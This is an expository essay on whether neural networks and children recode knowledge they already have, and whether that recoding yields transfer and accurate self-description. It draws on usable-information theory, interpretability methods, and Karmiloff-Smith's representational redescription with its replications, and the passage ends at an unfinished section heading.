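# Whether neural networks re-represent what they know, and whether this produces transfer and self-knowledge

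## What does it mean for a network to re-represent what it knows?

A system re-represents knowledge when it recodes what it already knows into a different internal format. Recoding adds no new facts, but it may let processes use facts that they could not use before. The developmental psychologist Annette Karmiloff-Smith proposed that children recode skills after mastering them. Researchers now ask whether artificial neural networks also recode what they know, because this might explain why some networks succeed on tasks that their training did not cover, and when a network's statements about itself are accurate.

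A neural network computes its output through a stack of layers, each made up of units. A unit takes a weighted sum of the numbers from the layer below and passes it through a fixed, usually nonlinear, function. Training changes the *weights* in those sums, which then stay the same from one input to the next. The *activations* are the units' values for a particular input. A representation is a pattern of activations that carries information used in later processing.

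Training starts from random weights and uses gradient descent to reduce the *training loss*, a number that grows as the network's outputs move away from the desired ones. Each step adjusts every weight slightly in the direction that lowers the loss, usually on a small random batch of examples (stochastic gradient descent, or SGD). Many settings of the weights reach the same low loss, and *regularisation* favours some of them, for instance those with small weights. Language models are first trained to predict the next word in a very large body of text (*pretraining*), then trained more briefly on a narrower set of examples (*finetuning*).

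A network can recode what it knows on two timescales. Within a single forward pass, a later layer can put information from an earlier layer into a new format. Over the course of training, the weights can change so that the same input produces a different pattern of activations, even if the output never changes.

### Three claims and a rival account

Knowledge is *implicit* when it guides performance on a task but other processes cannot use it and the learner cannot report it. It is *explicit* when other processes can use it and, in its fullest form, when the learner can state it. However, Budding (2025), in *What Do Large Language Models Know?*, follows the philosopher Martin Davies in reserving "explicit" for rules that a system stores and retrieves, as an old-fashioned expert system does. On this view, neural networks can have at most tacit knowledge, an internal structure that causes their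 behaviour to follow a rule. Gao, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Knowledge-Centric AI*, call knowledge explicit only when it sits in a medium separate from the agent that produced it, such as a document or a database. Both of these accounts rule out explicit knowledge in a network's weights more or less by definition. The functional definition given first leaves the possibility open and allows a network to hold one fact more explicitly than another.

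The hypothesis that networks re-represent what they know combines three claims. The reorganisation claim is that networks recode knowledge they already have, as opposed to just adding to it. The transfer claim is that this recoding causes success on new facts or tasks. The self-description claim is that it also makes a system's statements about its own behaviour, knowledge or internal states accurate. Evidence for one claim may not support the others. A network could recode its knowledge more neatly without gaining transfer or accurate self-description. It could also transfer well but describe itself only by repeating claims about language models from its training text. Some of those descriptions would be true, so self-knowledge requires more than accuracy. The state being described must also help produce the description.

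The rival account explains transfer by the variety of the training data. Facts stored in a model's weights are hard to extract unless they appeared in diverse forms during pretraining, which Gao and colleagues list as a known weakness of storing facts this way. On this account, a network trained on twenty phrasings of a fact has learned twenty ways to retrieve it, and it can answer a new question that happens to resemble one of those phrasings without having recoded the fact. Ordinary training does little to separate the two accounts, since longer training usually means both more processing and more data.

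*Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* (Kumar, Clune and colleagues, 2025) illustrates how hard it is to tell whether a network has re-represented what it knows. GPT-3, a language model from 2020, added up pencils, pens and erasers correctly in three trials out of three, but got the same sum wrong in all three trials when the objects were chickens, ducks and geese. GPT-4 did not make this mistake. Kumar and colleagues allow that the separate adding procedures may have merged into one, or that GPT-4 may simply have seen enough sums about animals, and we can't tell which is right from the answers alone.

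### Why recoding can help although it adds no information

Information theory seems, at first, to leave recoding nothing to do. The *mutual information* I(X;Y) between two quantities is the number of bits by which learning X reduces uncertainty about Y. The data-processing inequality states that no function t can raise it:

I(t(X);Y) ≤ I(X;Y).

The activations in a layer are a function of the input, so they cannot carry more information about the right answer than the input does. Similarly, the final weights are a function of the training data and some random numbers, so further computation on the same data cannot give the weights information about the world that the data lacks.

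Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, point out that Shannon's measure assumes a reader with unlimited computing power. An encrypted message has the same mutual information with the sender's plans as the plain text has, because unlimited computation could decrypt it. For any actual reader the plain text is worth a great deal and the cipher next to nothing. They therefore define information relative to a class V of permitted readers. Each reader in V takes X and returns a probability for every possible value of Y. Its surprise is minus the logarithm of the probability that it gave to the true value. H_V(Y|X) is the smallest average surprise that any reader in V can achieve, and H_V(Y) is the same minimum when the readers do not get to see X. The usable information is the difference:

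I_V(X → Y) = H_V(Y) − H_V(Y|X).

V must allow its readers to ignore X, so that seeing X never hurts and the difference is never negative. If V contains every possible reader, the formula equals Shannon's mutual information. For smaller classes, the data-processing inequality no longer holds. For example, when t is decryption and V is a class of ordinary language-processing functions, I_V(X → Y) is close to zero, while I_V(t(X) → Y) is much higher.

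For example, let A and B be independent fair coin flips, coded 0 or 1, and let Y be their exclusive or (XOR), which is 1 when exactly one of them is 1. The pair (A, B) carries 2 bits of Shannon information and determines Y. Let V contain only linear readers. A linear reader computes a score uA + wB + c, where u, w and c can be any constants, and uses the logistic function to convert the score into a probability that Y = 1.

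| A | B | Y = A XOR B | Linear score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | c |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | w + c |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | u + c |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | u + w + c |

The scores should be high in the two cases where Y is 1 and low in the two where Y is 0, but each pair adds up to u + w + 2c. Any choice of u, w and c that raises the total score where Y is 1 therefore raises it by the same amount where Y is 0, so the best a linear reader can do is give every case a probability of one half. Its surprise is then 1 bit, the same as for a reader that sees neither A nor B, so the usable information about Y is 1 − 1 = 0 bits.

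Suppose the network now gains a unit C that computes the XOR of A and B. A linear reader can put a large weight on C, so its surprise falls towards zero and the usable information rises to 1 bit. The Shannon information doesn't change. The triple (A, B, C) still takes only four equally likely values, so it carries 2 bits in total, as the pair did, and its Shannon information about Y is still 1 bit. *Data Checklist* (2024), which measures usable information in datasets, describes features like C as creating no new information and only making existing information more usable.

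The result depends on the choice of V. For readers with a hidden layer of their own, Y is fully usable from the start and C contributes nothing. A claim that a network has made some knowledge more explicit is therefore incomplete unless it specifies which process can now use that knowledge. The process might be the next layer, a skill the network learned for another task, or the computation that produces words, and a format that suits one of these may be useless to another. Usable information also describes only what the best reader in V could do, so whether the network contains such a reader has to be tested separately.

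### How researchers look for recoding

The simplest instrument is a *probe*, a small classifier trained to read one piece of information from a network's activations. A probe's accuracy is in effect an estimate of usable information, with V set to whatever kind of classifier the probe is. Because a probe may compute the information itself, researchers use controls. They run the same probe on the raw input or on the activations of an untrained network, or they reassign the labels at random, so that only a probe with enough capacity to memorise could succeed. *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (2026) contains a formal counterpart of the raw-input control, which measures the extra information about Y that a reader can use when given one variable in addition to another it already has. Given A and B, the unit C scores 1 bit on this measure, and a second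 copy of A scores 0.

Even a well-controlled probe doesn't show whether the network uses the information the probe can read. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026), which covers the idea that networks encode concepts as directions in activation space, separates the claim that a feature is readable from the claim that it is used. Representation formation means that a feature becomes readable by a linear classifier at some layer. Representation use means that later computation draws on that feature to produce the output, and testing this requires a specified intervention on the representation. Either claim is falsifiable only if it concerns one particular feature, so on this view the general question of whether the hypothesis is true is not well defined.

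Researchers can use similarity measures to track how a network's representations change during training. They save copies of the weights at different times, called checkpoints, feed the same inputs to each, and compare the resulting activation patterns. A common method is to compute how similar the patterns are for every pair of inputs at each checkpoint, then compare these pairwise similarities across checkpoints. This method ignores harmless changes, such as renumbering the units. If the similarity between two checkpoints falls while their outputs agree, the internal code has changed. But the measure cannot distinguish improvement from drift, because a network that drifted among equally good codes would show the same fall in similarity.

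Usable information could help here because it is asymmetric. In the two-bit example, a linear reader can recover A and B from the enlarged code but cannot recover C from the original one. Measuring usable information in both directions between an early and a late checkpoint would indicate which one makes more information available to a given class of readers.

A more demanding test is to train a decoder in one condition and check whether it works in another. Bernardi, Benna and colleagues (2020) developed this test for recordings from monkeys in *The geometry of abstraction in hippocampus and prefrontal cortex*. On each trial, a monkey saw one of four familiar images and had to release a button or keep holding it. For two of the images, a correct response earned a reward. After 50 to 70 trials, the rules for all four images changed at once, without any signal. The monkeys evidently tracked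 which set of rules was in force (the hidden context), because once they had seen one or more images under the new rules, they performed above chance on images they had not yet seen since the switch.

To learn how neurons coded the context, Bernardi and colleagues trained a linear decoder to tell the two contexts apart on some kinds of trial, such as rewarded ones, and tested it on the kinds left out of training. They call a variable abstract when this cross-condition generalisation is better than it would be if the activity patterns were arranged at random.

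Ordinary decoding is a much weaker test. Suppose each condition evokes its own random pattern of firing. With enough neurons, a decoder trained on all the conditions can separate the two contexts, but one trained only on the rewarded half performs at chance on the other half, so context can be decoded only for conditions included in training. Bernardi and colleagues report that in the hippocampus, two areas of prefrontal cortex and simulated networks, several variables were abstract at the same time, and a linear decoder could still read many other groupings of the conditions.

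These two properties can conflict, as the XOR example shows. The four patterns of (A, B) form a square. A decoder that learns to read A where B is 0 works just as well where B is 1, but XOR is unreadable. Adding the unit C at full strength moves the four points to the corners of a regular tetrahedron. XOR is now readable, but a decoder that learned A where B is 0, with its boundary midway between the two patterns, drops to chance where B is 1. With C at half strength, XOR is readable and the decoder for A still generalises. Bernardi and colleagues found in simulations that a surprisingly wide range of such partial distortions preserves both abilities. Adding usable information about one variable can therefore reduce generalisation about another, and a recoding has to avoid this if it is to support transfer.

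*Neural representational geometries reflect behavioral differences in monkeys and recurrent neural networks* uses a similar analysis to track how a rule is represented within a single trial. In one monkey, a decoder could read the rule early on, but cross-condition generalisation for it was at chance. The rule became abstract only later, after the cue had disappeared. In the other monkey, the rule was already the most abstract variable in the early period. The first monkey's data are consistent with recoding within a trial, but the geometry cannot rule out that the later, abstract signal reached the recorded neurons from elsewhere in the brain.

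*Causal intervention* means changing or removing an internal representation to see whether behaviour changes. Budding discusses experiments from 2022 in which Meng and colleagues located a language model's stored association between the Eiffel Tower and Paris and replaced Paris with Berlin. The model then answered other prompts as if the tower were in Berlin, and placed the Brandenburg Gate on the walk to it. This is evidence that one structure served many prompts. Behaviour alone would not have established this, because different internal rules can produce the same answers. For example, a classifier might tell cats from dogs by ear shape or by pupil shape, and the two rules would agree on ordinary pictures.

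An intervention can push a network into a state it would never reach on its own, which makes the result hard to interpret. More importantly, even a successful intervention shows only how the network works now, not how it came to work that way. Evidence for re-representation must compare the network at an earlier and a later time, and show that the representation affects some new use that it didn't affect before.

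### Same output, different organisation

This machinery is necessary because a network's performance need not reveal its internal organisation. Kumar and colleagues demonstrate this using a picture of a skull. Their networks take a pixel's coordinates and its distance from the centre, and return a colour. One picture therefore shows a network's output for every possible input. Each hidden unit's activations can also be shown as a picture, so an observer can see the whole computation.

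One of the networks, which draws a skull, came from Picbreeder, a website where visitors bred images. Visitors chose their favourites from a screen of 15, and an evolutionary algorithm varied the networks that drew them, without a set target. Kumar and colleagues converted the skull network into an ordinary layered network that computes the same function. They then used SGD to train a second network with the same architecture from random weights until it drew what looks like the same skull.

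In the evolved network, left-right symmetry appears in early layers and persists, and distinct units correspond to the overall shape, the eyes, the nose and the mouth. In the SGD network, the two halves become symmetric only in the final layer, and the units in earlier layers form a disorderly patchwork. Changing single weights in the evolved network can open the mouth or close one eye, while similar changes to the SGD network smear the picture. Kumar and colleagues call the evolved network's organisation a *unified factored representation*, in which each regularity has one mechanism and independent features are kept apart. They call the SGD network's organisation a *fractured entangled representation*. They hypothesise that conventional training towards a fixed objective tends to produce this second kind, in large models as well as small ones. *Towards Error-Centric Intelligence II* (2025)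 states the problem more generally, observing that two representations can be equivalent on everything one observes and still behave differently under intervention.

If the hypothesis is right, networks could gain a lot from re-representing what they know. Kumar and colleagues suggest that people do this deliberately, without new input, as when someone with two overlapping maps realises that they show the same place. The researchers see no clear counterpart in language models, though neither claim is based on an experiment.

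The skull example clearly shows that networks with the same output can have very different internal structures. It is much weaker evidence about how common fracture is. Each network draws only one picture, and the evolved network was formed in a completely different way from the SGD-trained one. Its ancestors were symmetric long before they looked like a skull, people selected the images they liked, and its architecture started small and grew. Kumar and colleagues cite earlier work in which the same kind of evolutionary algorithm produced bloated networks when aimed directly at Picbreeder images. They take this as a hint that the open-ended search matters more than the algorithm. They also consider whether the SGD network's representation is orderly but was viewed along the wrong axes. The contrast between the networks remained when they changed the axes and when they varied the weights in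 random directions.

For large models their evidence is mostly behavioural, and much of it comes from a few prompts to models that have since been replaced. GPT-4o, for instance, could substitute numbers at given positions in a list but failed at the same task with words. Such failures fit the hypothesis, but a few wrong answers don't prove that a network is badly organised inside, just as a perfect picture doesn't prove that it is well organised. The failures might instead come from too little training data, as the rival account holds.

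There is also evidence that gradient descent itself is not the cause. In *Compositionality Emerges in a Narrow Depth-Connectivity Regime*, Do, Shah and colleagues (2026) kept the sparse wiring of the evolved network, reinitialized its weights and trained them by gradient descent. Partly symmetric, reusable features appeared. They then took a dense network, repeatedly deleted units that nearly duplicated others in the same layer, and retrained the remaining network on the same image. As the network shrank from 5,477 weights to 343, its features became more orderly. Other pruning methods did not achieve this at the same size. The effect was strongest at a particular number of layers for each image and weakened with more or fewer layers.

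Their score is rough because it counts every weight that one can perturb while a vision-language model still recognises the skull, including weights that hardly affect the picture. Still, the pruning experiment comes closer to re-representation than the original comparison does, because a network that had already learned the image ended up organised differently without receiving new data, although the experiment did not measure transfer.

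### Holding the data fixed and testing the cause

To separate recoding from the rival account, an experiment has to hold the training data constant and vary only the amount or kind of processing. In such a *fixed-data comparison*, one version of the network might make more passes over the same examples, apply its layers more times before answering, or train under a different loss. If that version transfers better, extra facts cannot be the reason, because it received none.

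Whether a network has re-represented what it knows or learned something new depends partly on what counts as data. When a second, stronger model rewrites the examples, it can add information it learned elsewhere. When one version uses more computation, a control has to use the same amount in a way that should not reorganise anything. The test questions must also have answers that follow from the training data because, by the data-processing inequality, recoding the data cannot add information that was missing from it.

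Even a clean comparison of this kind shows only that processing in general produces the gain, and extra passes might just strengthen faint memories. The *causal test* is meant to show whether the new representation is responsible. Researchers first identify the representation and check that it appears no later than the gain in transfer. They then remove it and see whether the gain disappears, ideally with performance on the original task intact. The strongest result would be to install it in a network that lacks it and obtain the gain without further training. The test for self-description is similar. Changing the model's internal state should change its report to match, in cases where the answer could not be inferred from the model's visible behaviour or its training text.

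In *Are UFOs Real?*, Sheppard, Albalak and colleagues (2026) trained transformers, the type of network behind language models, on division modulo 97. For some runs they added a regulariser, a second network that learns to compress the transformer's activations and penalises patterns that are hard to compress. In a typical pair of runs with matching settings, the regularised transformer reached 99% accuracy on held-out problems in about a twelfth of the training steps the other needed. More varied data cannot explain the difference, so the experiment meets the data requirement. Both transformers eventually reached that accuracy, so the result concerns the speed of grokking, a kind of generalisation that arrives late in training. The step count also leaves out the work that goes into the second network. Showing that the regular patterns themselves caused the speedup would still require intervening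 on them.

Lehman and Stanley (2026), in *Unified Factored Representations Resist Catastrophic Forgetting*, took the opposite approach, comparing networks with matching outputs but different internal organisation. In the simplest case, the target is y = |x|. A hand-built network computes it as max(0, x) + max(0, −x), so that a single weight can set the slope on both sides of zero. Other networks learned the same function through SGD. Lehman and Stanley then finetuned every network on positive x alone, moving the slope from 1 to 0.25 and back in small steps for 20 rounds, and measured the error on negative x. The hand-built network degraded only slightly, while the SGD networks got worse much faster. Picbreeder networks showed the same advantage over networks trained with SGD to reproduce their images.

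The advantage disappeared when the new target clashed with the network's organisation, as with a sawtooth function or an X painted across one side of the skull. Adding spare units to the Picbreeder networks made forgetting worse, which fits the idea that further training uses those units to build new, disconnected features. Most of the finetuning targets for the images came from the Picbreeder networks, which could have favoured those networks. But the advantage also held for two targets that an image-editing model produced, though not every such target worked equally well.

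So a network's internal organisation affects what later training does to it, even when the difference doesn't show in its outputs. But none of the networks in these experiments became well organised by reworking what they had already learned. The good organisation came from a designer or from thousands of human choices on a website. In one variant, SGD networks also learned to imitate the internal distances of a well-organised teacher. They forgot less than plain SGD networks, but their organisation came from the teacher.

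## Do children redescribe skills they have already mastered?

Karmiloff-Smith trained in Jean Piaget's laboratory in Geneva. Piaget's theory made conflict and contradiction major sources of cognitive progress, while her own theory, representational redescription, starts with a child who already performs well. *Précis of Beyond modularity* (Karmiloff-Smith, 1994) defines redescription as a gradual process that makes information already in a cognitive system explicit to that system. A four-year-old who picks the right article for a noun already has the grammar somewhere in the system, because it guides what the child says, but may need several more years to notice, correct or explain the choice.

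### Four levels and three phases

The full version of the theory dates from 1986 and has four levels of representation. At the implicit level (I), a skill is a procedure that the child can run from start to finish, but no other process can access its parts. Procedures for similar problems stay separate even where they share steps. The first redescription produces level E1, which captures what several procedures have in common, though the child is not yet conscious of it. At level E2, the knowledge becomes accessible to consciousness but keeps the code in which the child first learned it. Level E3 recasts it in an abstract code common to all domains and easy to turn into words. *Representational redescription and the development of cognitive flexibility* (Spensley, 1995) explains that, in the theory, this last step does not always happen and no spontaneous behaviour reveals it.

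Redescription leaves the earlier representations in place. In *Cognizers’ Innards and Connectionist Nets*, Abrahamsen (1993) says the learner ends up with representations at several levels and can select whichever suits the task.

The three phases describe what the child does using representations at these levels. In phase 1 the child attends to feedback from the world, treats each problem separately and reaches what Karmiloff-Smith calls behavioural mastery, using level I representations. In phase 2 the child relies mainly on an internal organisation of the task (level E1), sometimes disregarding plain evidence from the world. In phase 3 the child balances this internal organisation with external feedback. Behaviour may then look the same as in phase 1, but it depends on representations at level E2 or E3.

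McClelland (2021), in *Representational redescription*, picks out two assumptions that Karmiloff-Smith stressed. One is that children start to redescribe a skill once they have a stable procedure that works. A child whose answers are already right gets no corrections, so the pressure to reorganise has to come from within. The other is that the process recurs for each aspect of language or thought as experience accumulates, rather than happening at a particular age, so the same child can be in phase 3 for articles and phase 1 for drawing. These assumptions make the theory testable, because the first would be wrong if children redescribed knowledge that was still giving them wrong answers, and the second if all their skills changed together.

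### Articles in French

Some of the first detailed evidence came from French-speaking children learning articles and possessives. In their *Introduction* to a collection of Karmiloff-Smith's papers, Thomas and Johnson describe how she set up situations that called for these words and then asked the children why they had chosen them. Children began to use the correct forms between the ages of four and five. Later they began to correct themselves, switching from one form to another partway through, as if they were monitoring what they said. They became able to explain their choices last. One child, aged eight years and four months, explained saying "the book" by pointing out that only one of the objects was a book.

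This order is weak evidence for recoding, because explaining grammar is harder than using it and the children may just have become better at explaining. A mistake some children make in French is better evidence. *Un mouchoir* can mean either "a handkerchief" or "one handkerchief". In phase 2, a child may say *un de mouchoir* for "one handkerchief" and keep *un mouchoir* for "a handkerchief", giving separate forms to two meanings that French expresses with one word. In phase 3 the extra marking disappears and the child's speech sounds correct again.

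Adults don't speak this way, so the child probably didn't copy the mistake from them. A failure to communicate doesn't seem to have prompted it either, because the original form was correct. The child appears to have noticed something about words they already used, which is what redescription at level E1 is supposed to produce.

### When children who could balance blocks begin to fail

The best-known evidence comes from an experiment that Karmiloff-Smith published with Bärbel Inhelder in the mid-1970s. They asked 67 children, aged four and a half to nine and a half, to balance wooden blocks on a metal bar one centimetre wide. Some blocks were evenly weighted and balanced at the middle. Others were visibly heavier at one end. A third kind looked even but had metal hidden in one end, so it balanced off-centre.

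In Karmiloff-Smith's 1984 account, the youngest children balanced every block. They slid each one back and forth until it felt right, and took the blocks in no particular order. The middle group, aged about six or seven, put every block on the bar at its geometric centre. When an uneven block fell, they put it back in the same place, and eventually declared it impossible to balance. They persisted even when the experimenter left an identical block balanced in front of them. The oldest children also tried the centre first, but soon adjusted, and then used what they learned from one block to place the next of the same type.

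The middle group's failures suggest recoding rather than a loss of skill, because the children could still balance the blocks by feel when they closed their eyes. The old procedure was intact, but something new was overriding it. They failed on the blocks that did not fit the rule that things balance in the middle, but handled the others well. Karmiloff-Smith compared this with English-speaking children who say "went", later say "go-ed", and then return to "went".

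Such U-shaped curves are rare, and the theory does not require them. If the new, more general procedure gives the same answers as the old ones, performance stays level while the representation changes. A dip in performance can therefore support the theory, but the lack of one does not count against it.

A dip can also have other causes. Some critics, including the psychologist David Klahr, have argued that U-shaped curves are artefacts of how researchers measure performance. Robert Siegler's studies of a balance scale, which Spensley discusses, show how such an artefact can arise. A child sees weights hanging at various distances from the pivot and predicts which side will go down. Siegler described a series of increasingly complete rules for making this prediction. Under the first, the child looks only at the number of weights. Under the third, the child considers both weight and distance,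 but guesses when one side has more weight and the other side's weights are farther from the pivot. Under the fourth, the child multiplies weight by distance for each side and compares the results.

Suppose three weights hang at distance 2 on the left and one weight hangs at distance 4 on the right. The products of weight and distance are 6 and 4, so the left side goes down. A child using the first rule gets this right because there are more weights on the left. A child using the third rule knows more but has to guess among three answers (left, right or balanced), and will be right about one time in three. A child using the fourth rule gets it right again. On this problem, accuracy follows a U-shaped curve while understanding steadily improves, and the child need not have recoded anything.

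The closed-eyes test supports the block study against this alternative, because it shows that the children still had a working method they were not using. It doesn't show where the centre rule came from. If the younger children had really been balancing lopsided blocks as easily as even ones, summarizing those successes would hardly produce the rule that everything balances in the middle. The rule fits everyday experience with spoons and rulers only slightly better, and experience with evenly weighted toys better still, so children may have brought it to the task from elsewhere.

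### What happened when Spensley repeated the block study

The original paper described seven sequences of actions in detail but gave no figures for success. Karmiloff-Smith later condensed the seven sequences to three to fit the phases. Spensley ran a partial replication with 30 children aged four to eight, using cardboard blocks. She measured how far each balance point lay from the block's centre, as a percentage of the distance from the centre to the end. The table shows how many children in each age group balanced each of four small blocks.

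| Age | Even weight (0%) | Slight hidden weight (22%) | Visible weight (42%) | Heavy hidden weight (49%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 100% | 100% | 60% | 20% |
| 5 | 83% | 33% | 17% | 0% |
| 6 | 100% | 100% | 75% | 63% |
| 7 | 100% | 100% | 80% | 80% |
| 8 | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

Performance dips at age five, and Spensley saw some five-year-olds fixate on the centre just as Karmiloff-Smith had described. But there were only four to eight children at each age, and the four-year-olds could use a bar more than twice as wide as the one for older children. The five-year-olds also gave up more readily, and Spensley had to drop three of them for this reason. She acknowledged these flaws.

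The youngest children are a bigger problem for the theory. Only one four-year-old in five balanced all four blocks, so most of them had not reached the mastery that is supposed to come before redescription. Like the older children, they also started near the centre and took longer the further away the balance point was. If they had been going by feel alone, every block should have taken them about equally long. Many children balanced more than the even block but not all four, which does not fit any of the three phases. Spensley concluded that only some children might go through a period of strictly following the centre rule. Joiner and colleagues found smooth improvement without distinct phases, although they tested only visibly weighted blocks.

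So the dip may be real, but the evidence that it follows mastery is poor. Both studies also compared different children at different ages, and older children have handled more objects. Neither study held experience constant, as a fixed-data comparison would, so neither can show whether the older children had recoded old knowledge or gained new knowledge.

### People and houses that do not exist

Karmiloff-Smith needed evidence from a skill where no dip occurs, and found it in drawing. By the age of four or five, most children can draw a simple person or house. In a 1990 study, she asked children aged four to six and eight to ten to draw a person, a house and an animal, and then to draw ones that do not exist. Nearly all of them succeeded. The younger children changed the size or shape of a part, or left something out. The older ones also moved or added parts and borrowed from other categories,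 for instance by giving a house wings.

She attributed this to a drawing procedure that the younger children could run only in a fixed order. They could alter a step or stop early, but could not break off in the middle to insert something. To check that they weren't simply less inventive, she told eight more children of about five what to draw. They could draw a house with wings, since they could add the wings after finishing the house. But when asked for a man with two heads, seven of the eight laboriously drew a second body with its own arms and legs.

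Spensley noticed that the 1990 study had examined mostly finished pictures and had not systematically recorded the order in which children drew the parts. In her first experiment she filmed 28 children, 16 of them aged four to six, as they drew men under several conditions. During one drawing she knocked a jar of pens to the floor and asked the child to help pick them up. Every child she interrupted carried on without hesitation from where they had stopped. When she asked for a man with a beard, all but two drew the beard along with the face, and those two were not among the youngest. Only three of the 28 drew the recurring parts in the same order every time. Of the 12 younger children who changed something to make a man who doesn't exist, 11 made the change partway through the drawing.

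These children may already have moved beyond phase 1, so Spensley repeated the experiment with eight children aged between three and a half and almost five. Spensley found no fixed procedure in this group either. The youngest three could not yet reliably draw a recognisable man.

She did find the same age difference in the kinds of changes children thought of, though only three children, all in the older group, added new parts. To learn whether younger children couldn't make such changes or just didn't think of them, she gave 15 children aged four to six explicit instructions, such as to draw a man with too many of something or with legs in the wrong place. Fourteen managed all the changes. The exception, a girl aged five years and one month, did draw two men when she tried to give a man two heads, though she worked on both at once and gave each four arms. In a last experiment, ten children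 took an average of 99.7 seconds to copy a two-headed man and 98.9 seconds to copy a man with a hat and bow tie. The slow copying Karmiloff-Smith reported therefore seems to be a feature of copying in general.

Karmiloff-Smith accepted these points but replied that drawing is an unusually difficult test case, because the marks on the paper show a child where to resume. She still held that early representations in other skills have to run in sequence. This defence is reasonable, since speech and piano playing leave no such trace, but it means the drawing studies no longer support the claim she designed them for.

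Spensley suggested that children's drawing becomes more flexible because they get better at planning or can keep more in mind. Changing the size of a head requires attention to only one part, whereas replacing a man's arms with a pig's trotters, as one nine-year-old did, requires keeping both the man and the pig in mind and matching their parts. The child's representation of a man could stay the same while more powerful processes extract more usable information from it, so the child would become more flexible without any redescription. None of the drawing experiments can rule this out, because they record only the drawings, not the representation.

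### When is a child successful enough?

According to the theory, redescription follows success, so the theory needs a definition of success. A block either balances or falls, but a drawing has no clear point at which it succeeds. Spensley points out that three-year-olds draw "tadpole" people, heads with legs attached, that adults can recognise, while few adults can draw a likeness of a particular person. Karmiloff-Smith's criterion was that the child draws familiar objects automatically, but she did not define automaticity. Spensley also did not see a plateau of stable success from which reorganisation could start. The children kept making small improvements, some of them borrowed from classmates, as when one child announced a plan to draw hands the way Julie did.

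Susan Goldin-Meadow and Martha Alibali challenged the same assumption in the peer commentary on the 1994 précis, asking whether a child must be right to redescribe. They study children whose gestures express something different from their words, and they treat this mismatch as a sign that the child's knowledge is in transition. If a child expresses a correct idea in gesture while still giving a wrong spoken answer, the child has knowledge in two formats before mastering the task. That would contradict the first commitment if the child formed one by recoding the other rather than learning the two separately.

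Mastery does not always lead to redescription. Adults speak their native language fluently but can't state most of its syntax, a puzzle that Thomas and Johnson list among the theory's open questions. Karmiloff-Smith pointed to savants, people with an exceptional isolated skill, as examples of mastery without the flexibility that should follow. Mastery is therefore not sufficient for redescription, though it may be necessary. This makes the theory harder to test, because it rules out redescription before mastery but does not predict when, or whether, it will happen afterwards.

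In *Beyond representational redescription* (1997), Spensley argues that other terms in the theory are also hard to define, including implicit information and the internal "metaprocesses" that are meant to do the recoding. Her alternative, Recursive Re-Representation, does not require prior success and treats re-representation as a general mechanism that operates throughout development. In her thesis, children re-represent by forming new representations of their own behaviour and surroundings, without any process that works directly on stored representations. Dropping the requirement of prior success removes the problem of defining mastery, but it also gives up the original theory's most distinctive prediction, that children redescribe skills after mastering them.

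Other commentators in 1994 wanted a different kind of mechanism. Thomas Shultz argued that artificial neural networks were already powerful enough to capture how children change with experience, and Steven Quartz and Terrence Sejnowski wanted the theory to fit what neurobiologists knew about the brain. Karmiloff-Smith accepted many of the suggestions but was disappointed that most commentators repeated her own admission that the framework was underspecified instead of offering solutions from their own fields. She and the philosopher Andy Clark had argued earlier that neural networks stop at the implicit level, where children's redescription begins. According to Thomas and Johnson, she eventually gave up the 1986 scheme of phases and levels but returned to the general idea in later work.

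### What the theory predicts for any learner

Even without its claims about drawing routines and the exact number of levels, the theory predicts an order of events. A learner first performs a task reliably. Its internal representation of the task then changes, without errors or new instruction to prompt the change. After that, the learner can use the knowledge in ways the original training did not require. If the learner ever describes what it knows, it does so last. The sequence should repeat for each skill, so a learner could explain one skill while still unable to adapt another.

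Performance need not dip, but if it does, errors should appear where a new general rule gives the wrong answer, as with the lopsided blocks, and performance elsewhere should hold up. The earlier skill should also survive and return when the learner can't apply the rule, as it did when the children closed their eyes. A drop across all cases, or the loss of the old skill, would look more like forgetting.

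The levels imply that transfer should come before verbal report, because E1 already links procedures that were separate, while only E3 is easy to put into words. The French children offer limited support for this order. They repaired their speech before they could explain it, but repairing one's own speech is quite different from succeeding at a new task. A learner that could state a rule before using it flexibly would be a counterexample, unless it had learned the statement from someone else. Schoolchildren often recite rules they have been taught, so a fair test has to use knowledge that the learner has never heard anyone describe.

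## What else could make implicit knowledge explicit in people?

Psychologists can teach adults something without describing it to them. In the serial reaction time task, a person presses the key that matches a target on a screen, as fast as possible, for hundreds of trials. The correct keys follow a repeating sequence that the experimenter does not mention. People speed up, then slow down when random trials replace the sequence, so they have evidently learned something about it. Many cannot report the sequence afterwards, but some can. On Karmiloff-Smith's theory, the people who can report it have recoded a skill that the others hold only as a procedure. Other accounts explain the difference without assuming that the original skill was recoded.

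### Stronger knowledge, and knowledge of one's own knowledge

Perhaps the knowledge simply improves until people can report it. Axel Cleeremans and Luis Jiménez proposed that a representation becomes conscious as it gains in stability, strength and distinctiveness. Esser, Lustig and Haider (2021), in *What triggers explicit awareness in implicit sequence learning?*, define stability as how long a pattern of activity lasts, strength as how many parts of the system take part and how active they are, and distinctiveness as how little the pattern overlaps with others. Practice raises all three. Weak associations are enough to speed up a key press, and strong ones also support verbal report.

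If the strengthening account is right, two people who represent a sequence equally well should be equally able to report it. Redescription allows them to differ, because one may have recoded the sequence and the other not. Native speakers can't state their own grammar, even though few kinds of knowledge get more practice. This is a puzzle for redescription, and it is also a problem for the simplest version of the strengthening account.

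Cleeremans later added a second learning system, in what he called the radical plasticity thesis. The first system learns the task, and its knowledge never becomes conscious. The second takes the state of the first as its input and learns to tell when the first has the right answer. *Theoretical Models of Consciousness* quotes his 2007 definition of consciousness as "the brain's theory about itself".

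This is much closer to redescription, and it borrows Clark and Karmiloff-Smith's contrast between knowledge in a system and knowledge available to that system. But the second system improves gradually from the first trial, by the same kind of learning as the first system, and need not wait for mastery. People's confidence should therefore start to track their accuracy while they are still making many mistakes. So far the main support comes from simulated networks that slowly learned to bet high only on their correct answers.

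Esser and colleagues object that knowing that one knows is different from knowing what the rule is. Ryan Scott and Zoltán Dienes make the same distinction for people who learn artificial grammars by studying strings of letters. Learners first discover that their feeling of familiarity picks out the correct strings, and may only later work out the rules by testing hypotheses. The radical plasticity thesis explains well how people come to know that they know, but it explains little about how they get from a justified feeling of confidence to stating the sequence.

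### Noticing a surprising change in one's own performance

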